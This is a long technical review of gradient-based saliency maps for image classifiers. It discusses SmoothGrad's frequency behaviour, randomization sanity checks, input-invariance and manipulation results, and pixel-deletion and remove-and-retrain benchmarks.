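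The premise that the network does not rely on the grainy pixels can therefore mean two things. It can mean that a tiny change to one of these pixels would not alter the score, which is false by the definition of the gradient. It can also mean that the decision would survive without the pixel, which is often true, as the blanked-out squares show. So a sensitivity map can be accurate even when removing the pixels it highlights has almost no effect.

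### Where the grain comes from

Smilkov and colleagues blamed the kinks in ReLU networks but called this a conjecture and asked for more evidence.

Kim and colleagues attribute the noise in gradient maps to irrelevant features that pass through the layers. In a ReLU network, a pixel gets a nonzero gradient only if active units connect it to the output, so a network that filtered out the background would produce clean maps. The researchers inspected the inner layers by eye and found that background features passed through about as readily as object features, but they left measuring this to future work. They also saw small background gradients in the upper layers of Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier, grow on the way back to the pixels. Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every unit where activation times gradient falls below a threshold. The maps are much cleaner, but setting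 the threshold at the 98th percentile of each layer almost guarantees a sparse map, so the cleaner maps don't confirm the explanation.

*Saliency strikes back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the grain to the layers that shrink the picture inside a network. *Max-pooling* keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the whole gradient goes back to that position. *Average-pooling* shares the gradient equally across the block. In a ResNet50, the fine-grained part of the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, while a version with average-pooling had clearly less fine grain. This is good evidence that the architecture produces part of the grain before any training.

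*Striding*, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, has a similar effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 2-by-2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is then −1 for one pixel in every block of four and 1 for the rest. The resulting pattern is correct, even though it looks like an artefact, because making one of the −1 pixels brighter does lower the output.

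Muzellec and colleagues treat the fine detail in gradients as noise. They predicted how the class score would change when the image was altered slightly, first with the full gradient and then with a gradient stripped of its fine detail. The errors were nearly the same, while gradients made of zeros, shuffled values or random numbers did worse. But the result of this test depends on how the image is altered. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, 1, 3 and 1, which smoothing turns into 2, 2, 2 and 2. If all four pixels rise by 0.01, both versions predict a change of 0.08. If the first and third rise by 0.01 and the others fall by 0.01, the score changes by 0.04, but the smoothed gradient predicts no change.

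Their method, *FORGrad*, removes detail finer than a cut-off chosen for each network and explanation method. On a ResNet50, it raised a faithfulness score based on inserting and deleting pixels from 0.18 to 0.27 for the raw gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. But the researchers chose the cut-off to maximise this same score, although they tested it on other images. Another measure, based on removing random groups of pixels, barely changed (0.40 to 0.39 for the raw gradient). The researchers think that measure is biased towards fine detail, but the insertion and deletion score could have the opposite bias.

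Herdt and colleagues obtained a less favourable result when they replaced most of the strided layers in trained networks with smoother ones. The change lowered a ResNet50's accuracy only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and maps drawn at the inner layers became less noisy. Averaged over the ImageNet networks and layers, maps made with DeepLIFT improved by 2% on the insertion score but became 12% worse on the deletion score. They think this is probably because striding makes the original network weight some pixels more heavily than others, so that it relies on fewer pixels. If so, the pattern in the original maps accurately reflected how that network weighted pixels, even though a network can do the task without such uneven weights.

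### What averaging removes

The pattern from a pooling layer is fine detail across the picture. SmoothGrad acts on a different kind of variation, namely how rapidly the class score rises and falls as the value of one pixel changes. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse it in terms of frequency. For a single input, one can write the score as a sum of waves,

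$$f(x) = \int \hat f(\omega)\, e^{2\pi i \omega x}\, d\omega,$$

where ω is the number of cycles per unit of pixel value and $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of that wave. Differentiating a wave multiplies it by $2\pi i\omega$, so the gradient amplifies rapid waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies each wave by $\mathbb E[e^{2\pi i\omega\varepsilon}] = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which damps rapid waves. SmoothGrad does both, so it multiplies the strength of each wave by

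$$|2\pi\omega|\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

To find the peak for positive ω, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero, which gives $1/\omega - 4\pi^2\sigma^2\omega = 0$ and therefore

$$\omega = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma}.$$

Each noise level thus favours one band of frequencies. For pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise of 0.1 favours waves with about 1.6 cycles over that range, and noise of 0.2 favours waves with about 0.8. The ripple in the earlier example, $0.1\sin(50x)$, has about 8 cycles, the frequency that noise of 0.02 favours most.

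Maps at different noise levels can therefore contradict each other. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_1) + 3x_2$ at $x_1 = 0$, with enough copies to make sampling error negligible:

| Noise level σ | SmoothGrad, input 1 | SmoothGrad, input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 6.0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 3 |

Input 1 ranks first up to a noise level of about 0.027, and input 2 ranks first above it. Each row is correct for its own blurred model, so a researcher who tries several noise levels and keeps the best-looking map is choosing between different answers, perhaps without realising it.

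The calculation also shows that averaging removes rapid variation whether or not the network's decision depends on it. For example, a network could detect a hidden mark by checking whether certain brightness values are odd or even. Its decision would depend entirely on those pixels, but averaging over noise of 26 brightness levels would remove their effect and leave the map blank. This example is artificial, but adversarial images show that tiny alterations can affect real networks too.

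Slower variation can disappear too. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad with symmetric noise captures only the part of the function that is antisymmetric around the input. Suppose a pixel is so close to its best value that all but the smallest changes lower the score, as in $f(x) = -|x|$ at $x = 0.01$. The raw gradient is −1, but SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives −0.08. The pixel looks unimportant because the slopes on either side of the peak nearly cancel.

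### The formula for squared gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues claim that SmoothGrad-Squared, the average of the squared gradients, also favours one band. Their formula is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\nabla f)^2\big] \propto \int \omega^2\, |\hat f(\omega)|^2\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\, d\omega.$$

At σ = 0.1, the ripple still supplies 12.5 of the mean square of 13.5, even though its exponential factor is only $e^{-50}$. More noise never removes this contribution, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel.

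The derivation wrongly equates the average squared gradient with the total power of a gradient that has already been smoothed. Smoothing before squaring removes fluctuations that the average squared gradient includes. The published proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself depends on this formula, so it also fails, although its conclusion is true. For example, if input 2 in the table had a slope of 4 instead of 3, the squared scores for inputs 1 and 2 would be 36 and 16 without noise but 13.5 and 16 at σ = 0.1. The ranking changes because the noisy copies include gradients other than the unusually steep one at $x_1 = 0$.

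The researchers use the formula to explain why squared gradients do better in pixel-removal tests. But the squared average keeps rapid variation, so squared gradients may instead do better because the fluctuations contain information about which pixels matter. The researchers also propose merging squared maps from many noise levels into one. The user then doesn't have to choose a level, but can't see any differences between the maps.

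### Networks with smoothed ReLUs

If kinks cause the grain, networks without kinks should have cleaner maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested this by replacing the ReLU with

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big),$$

a curve that rounds off the corner at zero and approaches the ReLU as β grows. They trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

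They measured the grain by the map's *expected frequency*, the average frequency of its patterns, weighted by each pattern's share of the map's power. A map with half its power at 2 cycles per image and half at 10 would have an expected frequency of 6. With ten training runs per dataset, the expected frequency rose with β on every dataset, so sharper corners did produce grainier maps.

The study also defines an *explanation gap* between the model $f$ and the smoothed stand-in $\tilde f$ that a method explains:

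$$\int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx.$$

For the raw gradient, the stand-in is the model itself and the gap is zero. Because the stand-in is usually not available, the researchers estimate the gap by the difference in expected frequency between the raw map and the method's map. These are the results for Imagenette, in units that are useful only for comparison:

| Map | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap | Smoothed (β = 0.9): frequency | Smoothed (β = 0.9): gap |
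|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The raw map of the smoothed network explains that network directly, so there is no gap between the map and the model. It is also less grainy than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, which is the strongest evidence that the noise comes from kinks in the ReLU network.

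But batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also made the maps considerably grainier, so kinks are not the only cause. Contrary to the prediction, a vision transformer had a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLUs (0.239) than with GELU, a smoother function (0.248). Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made almost no difference, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps cleaner.

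The networks in the main comparison were also weak, because the researchers stopped training at a fixed accuracy (60% for Imagenette) to keep the comparison fair. When they let training continue, the smoother networks ended up less accurate. Rapid variation may help a network classify, which would support the view that gradient noise is part of the model. Alternatively, the smoother networks may only have been harder to train.

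A map can have an estimated gap of zero and still highlight the wrong place, because moving a whole map to another part of the picture doesn't change its expected frequency. The estimate is unnecessary for SmoothGrad, because the stand-in is the blurred model, whose gradient is the SmoothGrad map, and one can compare that map with the raw gradient pixel by pixel. Even an exact gap would measure agreement with the raw gradient, which is the right standard only for someone who wants to know about tiny changes to the input.

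### Adversarial training

An *adversarially trained* network learns from images that an algorithm has altered, within a small limit, to make the network's error as large as possible. Shah and colleagues found that the raw gradient maps of such networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the irrelevant square. Since the method of drawing the map was the same as before, the misleading highlights come from the function that an ordinary network has learned, rather than from computing a gradient alone.

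In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the image received random noise, on three image datasets. But it worsened *relative output stability*, the ratio of the change in a map to the change in the logits, for which lower values are better. The ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on Imagenette. The maps could change noticeably while the logits barely moved. Part of the rise may come from steadier logits, since the ratio grows when the logits change less, even if the maps are no less steady.

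Adding a layer that blurs the network's inner activations during adversarial training lowered the values to 11.77, 2.54 and 2.77, though the improvement on CIFAR-10 was very small. Both methods reduced accuracy on unaltered images. On Imagenette, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the blurring layer added. An organisation could deploy such a network for its cleaner maps, but those maps would not explain the more accurate network it had given up.

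### What a smoothed map explains

Apart from sampling error, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the blurred model. How well it describes the original model depends on the size of the input change being considered. For example, at $x = 0$, the function $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ has a raw gradient of 6 but a SmoothGrad score of 1 with σ = 0.1.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by raw gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
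|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The raw gradient predicts the effect of the tiny change nearly correctly but overestimates the effect of the larger one sixfold, while SmoothGrad is close for the larger change and misses most of the effect of the tiny one. The ripple is part of the model in both rows, and it counts as an error only when someone uses the local slope to predict the model's output farther from the input.

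The noisy copies of a photograph allow a partial check on how far the blurred and original models agree, which nobody knows in advance. If most of the copies no longer receive the label "gazelle", the map largely describes how the network behaves on pictures that it classifies as something else. Even if most copies keep the label, the gradients may still differ, as they do for the rippled line. A pixel that stays bright in maps made at several noise levels probably matters for both small and large changes. If a pixel fades as the noise increases, the maps cannot show whether it is unimportant or matters only for small changes. Finding out requires changing that pixel and running the original network again.

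## Whether a map depends on the model it explains

A raw gradient map and a SmoothGrad map describe a network at different scales, but each is faithful only if it depends on what the network has learned. The map should change if that learning is undone and stay the same after any change that doesn't affect the network's calculation. Researchers can check both without knowing what the correct map looks like.

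### Random weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested the first requirement by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. They started with the top layer of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and redrew the map for the same photograph. Then they randomized the next block of layers too, and continued down the network until no trained weights were left after 17 steps. In other runs they randomized a single layer and kept the rest. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

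They compared each new map with the original using four measures: the rank correlation of the signed scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the similarity of the maps' edge directions, and the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance. As a check, they also compared gradient maps with maps of random numbers. All four measures were close to zero, so a high value means that two maps resemble each other.

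The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, hardly changed, however much of the network was random. In the same test on a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the map from the trained network was practically indistinguishable from the map from a copy with completely random weights.

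Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still recognisable after several blocks of the model had been randomised. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The change is therefore visible in a map that shows positive and negative scores in different colours, but a map of absolute values looks much as it did before.

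For digits, part of the apparent stability came from the measure. Adebayo and colleagues had first claimed, in the shorter paper that introduced VarGrad, that trained and random networks produce similar explanations both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly replied that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Two maps that share so many zeros have a high rank correlation whatever the other scores are. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute scores are unrelated, the correlation is

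$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2},$$

which is 0.98 for $p = 0.8$. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It fell no further because both maps still contain the same factor, the brightness of the pixels. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit image had an average correlation of 0.42.

### Shuffled labels

Nobody would use a network with random weights, so Adebayo and colleagues ran a second test with trained networks. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of those images. The network could only do this by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

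The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation, although the network had learned nothing about what distinguishes a 0 from other digits.

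SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. This is expected, because a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of the blurred model and depends only on the network's outputs around the photograph. If those outputs change, the map normally changes too. This isn't true of Guided Backpropagation, which can give opposite maps for two networks with identical outputs. When the weights were randomized, it gave nearly identical maps for networks with very different outputs.

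### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no training data and no network, yet its output looks strikingly like some heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. A person who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap may well take it as the reason for the answer "bird", even though the outline would be there whatever the network had learned. The researchers also blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and the Guided Backpropagation map looked much the same.

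The architecture of a convolutional network explains part of the resemblance. In a network with one small filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that adds everything up, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. Where brightness is uniform, all the units are in the same state, so all the pixels get the same gradient. The pattern of active units, and therefore the gradient, can vary only near an edge.

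A filter that has learned nothing can still produce a gradient map that marks an edge. For example, an arbitrary filter could add each pixel to its left neighbour and subtract its right neighbour. If part of a longer row has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, the result is positive everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where it is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and the ReLU outputs zero. The gradients are then 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, so the map is flat except around the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

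So a map can show edges even when the method depends on the model. In this example, the gradient accurately describes a network that happens to respond differently at edges. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation is that training changed its maps so little.

### Whether the verdict depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures decided the outcome. A trained network's map of a digit image should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same, because the picture contains nothing else to respond to. We may therefore learn nothing about the method if the two maps match. ImageNet photographs, with one large object near the centre, could have the same problem.

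In statistical terms the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers use for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the same picture $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ the network trained for task $t$ and $M'$ a random network. They then designed tasks for which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture:

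- For half of the digit images they deleted the bottom half and trained a network to detect the deletion. On a complete digit, its Guided Backpropagation map was clearly different from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Each was right 99% of the time, and each map highlighted the object that its network needed.
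- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. After training, the map covered only the espresso. The maps of a random network covered both photographs.

Guided Backpropagation and the raw gradient passed in all three cases. The evidence consists of example maps, but they are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) sensibly concludes that a failed test shows how strongly the network's architecture shapes the map for one combination of method and task.

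The original failures still matter. Someone with a single bone-age X-ray cannot use a picture of two objects instead, and the map for that X-ray is the same with or without training. The revised criterion is also very easy to meet, because the sum will usually be nonzero if the maps differ on just one artificial task. Yona and Greenfeld themselves worry that the requirement may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

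How strongly a map reacts to randomization depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps by eye on 15 sampled detections, using a checklist of six properties, with higher scores for stronger reactions.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | The same with SmoothGrad |
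|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In two of the three rows, the method made no difference. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, where it discards negative gradients. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the two methods give the same map. SmoothGrad didn't change any of the scores. It averages many maps, and if each map hardly depends on the weights, the average hardly does either.

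### Noise that scores well

The test rewards maps that change, and nothing changes as reliably as noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did worse than the gradient methods when the weights were randomized, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of the photograph and measured the drop in the network's output. They traced part of the contradiction to SSIM. For patches from two maps $A$ and $B$, one factor of that measure is

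$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a covariance of zero. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.0009$, the factor is 0.009, close to the best possible result. A method whose maps keep a correlation of 0.5 gets 0.50 and looks far worse, even if its maps are informative and the noise is not.

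Drawing a map twice for the same network would reveal whether it was just random numbers. This check doesn't detect the grain in a gradient map, which is the same every time for a given network but changes with almost any change in the weights. A low similarity score for the gradient therefore reflects both how closely the map follows what the network has learned and how grainy it is.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of noise in the maps by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the photograph before comparing them. The similarity scores of the gradient and of SmoothGrad rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation barely moved, so noise had made the gradient methods look better than they should have. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46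 for another, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the difference.

They also proposed a test that does not use SSIM. It measures how much the entropy of a map's scores, meaning how varied they are, increases when all the weights are randomized. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this test. That ranking is hard to interpret, because the test is based on the assumption that a random network should have a more complex map than a trained one, and a map of random numbers did not rank last in some settings.

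### What a half-random network still does

Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing only the upper layers leaves the trained lower layers in place. The network then computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ the random upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. In one example, they kept the lower layers of the VGG-16 network and randomized everything above. Relevance propagation gave low scores to a lake and to grass in both cases, and the trained layers already responded weakly to those areas.

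Strong activations also tend to stay dominant in later layers. Suppose a unit with random weights receives a group of large activations and an equal number of small ones, at most a fifth as large. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if the large group contributes positively, the small group has at most about a 6% chance of matching it. The parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the output too, whatever the later weights are.

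Networks with *skip connections*, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, preserve still more. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful map should also look much the same. The test would give a better score to a method that produced a completely different map, even though that map would describe the network less accurately.

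This is a good reason not to rank methods by how quickly their maps change as layers are randomized from the top down. It is a weaker defence of a map that stays the same when every weight is random, as in the bone-age example, because no trained layers remain to explain the similarity.

### What the test can still establish

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but recommend using it only to check whether randomization affects a map at all. This check is still useful, because if a map for a particular picture looks the same with trained and random weights, it can't help anyone find out what the network has learned from its data.

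Passing a randomization test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Some papers have drawn stronger conclusions from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes an image classification network, finds that the maps change a lot, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". The test doesn't establish this, because maps of random numbers would also change.

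*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test more cautiously, as one diagnostic among several. It randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and finds that maps from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, keep a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity is expected because the lower layers stay intact. But the last layers turn detected patterns into class scores, so a map that barely changes when they are randomized is unlikely to show why the network chose one class over another.

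### Adding a constant to every input

The opposite failure is a map that changes although the network's calculation does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, produced it by adding the same image $m$ to every input and correcting the network for it. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If the input becomes $x + m$ and the constant becomes $b - w \cdot m$, then

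$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

so every later number in the network, including the output, is the same as before. They call the requirement that the map should also stay the same *input invariance*.

Researchers compared maps from two versions of a digit classifier, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. The raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient times input gave different maps, as did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave identical maps, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. But when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in those maps as well.

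The linear model $2x_1 - x_2$ with inputs 1 and 3 shows what goes wrong. Its products of weight and value are 2 and −3. If we subtract 1 from both inputs and add 1 to the output to compensate, the output is still −1, but the products become 0 and −2. The original model would give these same contributions with a baseline of (1, 1). Shifting the data without shifting the baseline therefore amounts to choosing a new baseline, which changes what the map measures. If the baseline shifts with the data, even by the checkerboard, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as before. The problem is therefore less the formula than the assumption that "all zeros" or "all black" is neutral regardless of how the data was encoded.

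This can be exploited to manipulate a map. Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat and calculated a constant image that, when added to the input, would make gradient times input produce that drawing for one digit. They limited the added values to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The network classified as before, and the cat appeared in the maps of gradient times input, relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with both baselines. A cat is easy to notice in the explanation of a digit, but the researchers point out that a similar manipulation of a sound recording or a text might go unnoticed.

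Smoothing doesn't help here. SmoothGrad applied to gradient times input failed just as gradient times input did, because the constant is the same in all the noisy copies and the average retains it. SmoothGrad applied to the raw gradient passed, but the raw gradient had passed already. (So, for a uniform shift, would an edge detector. A method that ignores the model does well on tests of what should stay the same, so it has to face the randomization tests too.)

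### Small changes that move the map

An attacker can also leave the network alone and alter one picture. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a change δ that makes the map $I$ as different as possible, by some measure $D$, while a person sees no difference and the network gives the same label:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with no pixel value changing by more than } \epsilon.$$

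One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third moves the scores into a region the attacker chooses. Each takes up to 300 small steps. The search relies on how the gradient changes, but in a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear piece. The researchers therefore searched on a copy with smoothed ReLUs, then used the altered pictures against the original network.

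Ghorbani and colleagues attacked maps made with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT for 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and for small CIFAR-10 pictures. All three methods were vulnerable. In their examples, where each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness levels, the highlights moved from the object to parts of the picture that a person would consider unimportant. They imagine a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

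It is less clear whether these maps are wrong. The attack keeps the label but changes the network's scores and gradient. The rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ also has very different gradients at nearly identical inputs, and all of them are correct. Likewise, a raw gradient map that changes sharply between two nearly identical photographs may accurately show a sharp change in the network's sensitivities. But it misleads a doctor who reads it as the reason for the diagnosis, because the apparent reason changes even though the diagnosis stays the same.

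Smoothing partly protects against this kind of attack. For the rippled line, noise of 0.1 removes the jumps in the gradient, while noise of 0.02 only reduces them. Wang and colleagues found SmoothGrad more robust than the raw gradient to direct attacks. They also altered 200 ImageNet photographs using attacks that targeted only the raw gradient, and these changed the Integrated Gradients maps more than the SmoothGrad maps. An attacker who wants to change a SmoothGrad map therefore usually has to target it specifically, which takes much more computation. But they warn that an attacker may still find a nearby picture where the network behaves too differently for the chosen noise level to smooth out. More noise makes this harder, but it also makes the blurred model less like the network being explained.

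## Whether removing the highlighted pixels changes the prediction

A map can depend on the network it explains and still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to remove the highlighted pixels and run the network again. If the network relied on them, its prediction should change.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned this check into two widely used scores. They wanted an alternative to comparing heatmaps with object outlines drawn by people. A network may recognise a car partly by the road, and such a comparison would penalise a heatmap that correctly highlighted the road.

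### Deletion and insertion curves

*Deletion* removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and records the probability of the predicted class as it goes. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. *Insertion* starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and a larger area is better.

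Suppose a photograph of a goldfish is divided into four patches, A to D, and two heatmaps rank them in opposite orders. The table gives the model's probability for "goldfish" as the patches are removed.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Order D, C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

If straight lines connect the points, the areas are 0.31 and 0.65, so the map that ranks A first does better. Some researchers instead report the average drop, which is 0.70 for that map. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) traces this measure, the *area over the perturbation curve*, to work by Samek and colleagues in 2016.

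Inserting A, B, C and D, with the same fill for missing patches, produces the pictures in the bottom row of the table from right to left. Insertion therefore tests the low end of a ranking, by checking whether the network can make its prediction without the pixels that the map ranks lowest.

The same map can get a poor deletion score and a good insertion score. An example is a model that computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where either of two patches is enough evidence for "dog". Whichever patch the map ranks first, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0 under deletion and 0, 1 and 1 under insertion. The area under each curve is 0.75, which is poor for deletion and good for insertion.

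### A damaged image is an unfamiliar image

Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the replacement can itself affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon, so they used a blurred background when inserting pixels. When deleting pixels, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier could often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. They wanted deletion to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, but a fill that does this may also exaggerate how much the network relied on the missing pixels.

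*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts close to the real photograph and insertion starts far from it. It also shows that a map's resolution affects the two scores in opposite ways. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, finer maps from its own method improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

The more general objection is that the network learned from intact photographs, so its predictions on pictures with missing pixels may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Hooker and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, it classified only 0.5% correctly. New networks trained on pictures damaged in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information about the class was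 still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

Removing scattered pixels is especially disruptive. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that removing random pixels changed a network's output about as much as removing the pixels that several heatmap methods ranked highest. They attribute this to the many artificial edges that scattered removal creates. They instead remove the lowest-scoring pixels first and count a small change in output as success. This partly separates the effect of the artefacts from the importance of the pixels, but it only tests whether a map can identify pixels the network doesn't need.

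The result also depends on how the researchers process the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret's own method, FullGrad, did best in their removal tests when they used absolute values. The same processing did badly in a test that deletes strokes to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where it matters whether a pixel counts for or against each digit.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues based a benchmark on retraining, usually called *ROAR*, for "remove and retrain". For each method, they computed a map for every training and test image, then replaced the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each altered dataset and averaged their accuracy on altered test images, with lower accuracy indicating a better method.

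They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Two controls scored pixels without using the network, one at random and the other with an edge filter. The table gives accuracy in per cent after removing 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean square of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both use the raw gradient and 15 copies here.

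| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Raw gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
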